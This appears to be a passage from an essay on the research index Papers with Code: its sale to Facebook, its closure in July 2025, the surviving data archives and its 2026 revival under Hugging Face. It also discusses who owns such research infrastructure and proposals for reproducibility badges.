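Growth was a plausible reason to sell Papers with Code. The site charged its users nothing, relied heavily on its own annotators and, through sotabench, gave contributors free use of expensive processors. Facebook could pay for this, and it had a large research laboratory whose staff knew the organizers of the big conferences. Within a year of the sale, the team had released its completeness checklist and put its links on arXiv. A small independent company might have managed both, but it would have had to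 keep finding investors.

Facebook's own motives are less clear. Info-Tech Research Group, an outside analyst, guessed in *Why Did Facebook Acquire Another AI Startup* that automatic testing of code would help Facebook develop products faster, and that the site's users would be a good pool of recruits.

Some users were uneasy about Facebook controlling an index of mostly academic work. Others replied that Papers with Code only pointed to papers on arXiv and code on GitHub, so Facebook had not acquired the research. But Facebook had acquired the website where people kept the links and leaderboards up to date. It also had an interest in the rankings, because its own researchers competed for places on them. And it was the main developer of PyTorch, one of the toolkits the site tracked. In his post, Stojnic tried to settle these doubts by committing the team to the site's independence and to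 "supporting all frameworks and research areas". The post did not bind Facebook, though, and the promise to be "neutral, open and free" had no time limit.

The team later turned to language models. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a model trained largely on scientific papers, and presented it as a new interface to scientific knowledge. Meta, formerly Facebook, withdrew the public demo within days, after scientists showed that the model wrote convincing but false text. Stojnic and Taylor also co-wrote the 2023 paper on Llama 2, a general-purpose model that Meta let other people download.

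### The closure

Papers with Code stopped working on 24 or 25 July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) describes error pages, garbled text and unanswered questions on GitHub. Coursera dates the closure to 24 July. By 26 July the site's address led to the project's GitHub page, as cqsyf reported in *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*, a post on a forum for computer scientists. Within days it led instead to Trending Papers, a page run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

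Users had no warning, and Meta does not appear to have explained the decision publicly. The closest thing to an inside account is a June 2026 comment by "jeffreysmith", who said he had handled the purchase, in a Hacker News discussion, nielz_r's *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026). He found it "super sad" that Facebook had abandoned the site's original mission and "let the original community resource rot".

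He is almost certainly Jeff Smith, a former manager at Facebook's AI laboratory. Hugging Face's user profile *Jeff Smith* has the same username and links to Smith's personal website. Meta AI's *Jeff Smith* lists him as a research engineering manager whose work included reproducibility, and Smith has said elsewhere that he helped bring Papers with Code to Facebook, so he probably knew what the team had hoped to build. He later moved to another part of Meta and then left to start a company, so he may know less about why the site closed. He doesn't say in his comment who made the decision or when the neglect began.

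Codesota also describes a decline before the closure, saying that errors had made the site's later tables unreliable. It runs a competing site and calls itself the "stricter successor", so it has an interest in taking this view. Still, the two accounts agree. Both complain that Facebook stopped maintaining the rankings, and neither accuses it of tilting them in its own favour.

Trending Papers helps readers find new papers that are attracting attention, which was only a small part of what Papers with Code did. Hugging Face also had some leaderboards, but López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, point out that these had stricter entry rules. A model had to be publicly available on Hugging Face and work with the company's testing tools. Papers with Code had accepted a score for any model if the paper was public, so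 its tables could include models that nobody outside a company could download. The redirect also confused people, including one user in the Hacker News discussion who had assumed that Hugging Face had bought Papers with Code.

### What survived

Anyone could copy the site's data under its open licence, and several people did. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* is the easiest copy to find. Its files date from the end of July, according to its README, so they are close to the last state of the site:

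| File | Rows |
|---|---|
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 |
| Datasets | 15,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |

The last number is small for a site with thousands of leaderboards because each row of that file covers a whole task, such as image classification, and can hold many leaderboards.

Nobody seems to have a definitive count of what the site contained at the end. Codesota gives 9,327 benchmarks, 79,817 papers with code and 5,628 datasets as the peak. Those figures probably come from an earlier date, since the archive has nearly three times as many datasets. In a GitHub message, *The original data of paperswithcode*, linxid reported having collected "almost all the original data", including 575,748 papers and 11,745 leaderboards, and promised to release it within a week. The number of papers matches the archive's, which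 makes the leaderboard count more believable, though it is still one user's figure.

Researchers have continued to use the data. In *The Science Data Lake*, Wilinski (2026) combined it with seven other collections into a database of 293 million papers. Researchers could use this database to study, for example, whether papers that change the direction of a field are more likely to come with code. Wilinski had 513,000 records from Papers with Code, but the percentages in the paper imply that only about 140,000 are in the main combined table. The table matches papers by DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, and many of the site's records probably lacked one.

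López-Moreno and colleagues are more pessimistic about the closure, writing that it caused a loss of information that is "not fully recoverable". The losses they list include old benchmark tables, links to independent implementations, datasets with their benchmarks, and leaderboards for each task. People other than the papers' authors had contributed many of these entries, and the researchers argue that this is why the links disappeared with the site.

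Most of that list is in the archive, which has the evaluation tables and the links to code. The site's link data included community implementations. A link may be dead because somebody has deleted the repository, but that could also have happened while the site was open.

The claim is stronger for information that the site never offered for download, such as the handmade links between papers and the datasets they used. The archive's five files also lack a history of edits, so it may no longer be possible to find out who changed a result or what a leaderboard looked like on a given day. Private copies could fill some of these gaps. "Not fully recoverable" is probably right, but the losses are narrower than López-Moreno and colleagues suggest.

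For most users the greater loss was the service, because they could no longer search the site, correct a mistake or add a new result. The archived leaderboards stopped in July 2025, and such tables soon go out of date in a field where new records are set every few weeks. Wilinski calls the surviving data "a non-renewable resource".

### The revived site

Niels Rogge, a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, opened a new site called Papers with Code in mid-May 2026, at an address ending in .co instead of .com. Rogge, who posted on Hacker News as nielz_r, had been "a huge fan" of the original and missed being able to look up the state of the art in any branch of AI.

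AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, read the papers, find their code and project pages, and build the leaderboards. This is close to the autonomous curator that Stojnic had asked about in 2019, but the agents Rogge describes collect scores without running the code to check them. In June 2026 he was still verifying the results himself.

He had also started with well-known papers that he knew to be state of the art, such as those on the Qwen language models and on DINOv3, a computer vision model. This was a sensible way to get a useful site quickly, but it would miss record results he didn't know about, and obscure results were already the weak point of the old leaderboards.

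Some of the new features address old complaints. A week after the launch, Rogge's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) announced leaderboards with several metrics for the same benchmark, so a model is no longer judged by one number. For tests of coding agents, the site also reports the harness, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so without this information, differences in a table may reflect the software instead of the models.

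By August the search engine covered more than 110,000 papers. That is about a fifth as many as in the archive of the old site. Rogge explained the search engine in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026), and Plushcap's summary of the post gives the main steps:

1. One search looks for the exact words, which works well for titles and arXiv numbers.
2. A second search looks for similar meanings. A language model has turned every paper into a list of 256 numbers, and does the same to the user's query. Texts about similar things get similar lists, so the site can find a relevant paper even if it uses different words.
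3. The site merges the two rankings with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In its standard form, this gives each paper the score 1 ÷ (k + rank in the first search) + 1 ÷ (k + rank in the second), where k is a fixed number. With the usual k of 60, a paper that comes third in both searches beats one that comes first in only one of them.

If the second search fails or is slow to start, users get the results of the first. The site adds new papers to the index every hour, and both people and AI agents can search it.

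Readers on Hacker News mostly welcomed the revival. One said it was easy to submit a medical paper, while another was disappointed to find only AI topics. A third complained that "everyone claims SOTA" (state of the art) in object detection, which means finding and labelling things in a picture, so he had to test the models himself. Another user, marcindulak, had asked on GitHub about the old site's news feed when it disappeared and had since built his own. It searches new arXiv papers for the addresses of code-hosting sites, without using AI, and he accepts that some matches are wrong. He wanted to see every paper with code in a field, not only the popular ones.

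Codesota tries to do what sotabench did. It promises not to show a submission's score if the code doesn't run. But on the same page it makes an exception for commercial models that outsiders can use but not download, accepting a dated link to the source of the score instead. This exception matters a good deal because many of the strongest models are of this kind.

### Who owns the revived site?

In practice, the revived site belongs to Hugging Face. Rogge wrote on the company's blog that "we started a revival", the search tool's code is in the company's GitHub account, and users sign in with Hugging Face accounts. In a 2026 talk, *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents*, he presented the site as one of his team's projects.

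According to the same talk, much of the team's job is to persuade researchers to move models and datasets to Hugging Face from places such as Google Drive. Rogge argues that this helps everyone because the files become easier to find. The company also has its own interest in these moves, since they bring more material to its platform. A Hugging Face index of papers could favour work hosted there, just as Facebook's could have favoured Facebook's models, although the site does list papers and code from elsewhere.

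Smith wrote that Papers with Code had probably always belonged with Hugging Face, which he called "a better than average steward" of open-source projects. About two months later, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires AI project hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.9B* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had a buyer, Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most AI models run and releases models of its own. Within months of the revived site's launch, it was uncertain, as it had been for the original in 2019, whether a large technology company would keep paying for a free service that brought in little or no money.

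López-Moreno and colleagues think researchers should stop depending on companies for services like Papers with Code. In their view, its closure shows that even a popular service with a rich owner can disappear once it no longer fits the owner's priorities. They worry that the same could happen to OpenReview, which many conferences use for peer review, even though it has large sponsors.

Their argument is persuasive about companies, but independent projects don't always last either. GitXiv closed when its founder stopped maintaining it, and nobody kept the Association for Computational Linguistics' wiki page up to date. López-Moreno and colleagues themselves mention *ReScience C*, a volunteer-run journal that publishes replications of earlier research, which they think has been inactive since 2019. Facebook at least kept Papers with Code open and free for five and a half years.

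They would give the job to journals and conference publishers, which have to keep their records anyway. Independent researchers would choose a published paper, try to reproduce its results and send in a report. If reviewers accepted the report, the paper would get a badge with a link to the evidence, and the journal could reconsider the badge if contrary evidence appeared later. There would be separate badges for results reproduced with the authors' code and with new code written from the description. A journal could start with a trial of five to ten papers over six months.

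Such badges would show whether a reported score was true, which Papers with Code mostly did not establish. Somebody would still have to run the leaderboards to show which method was best.
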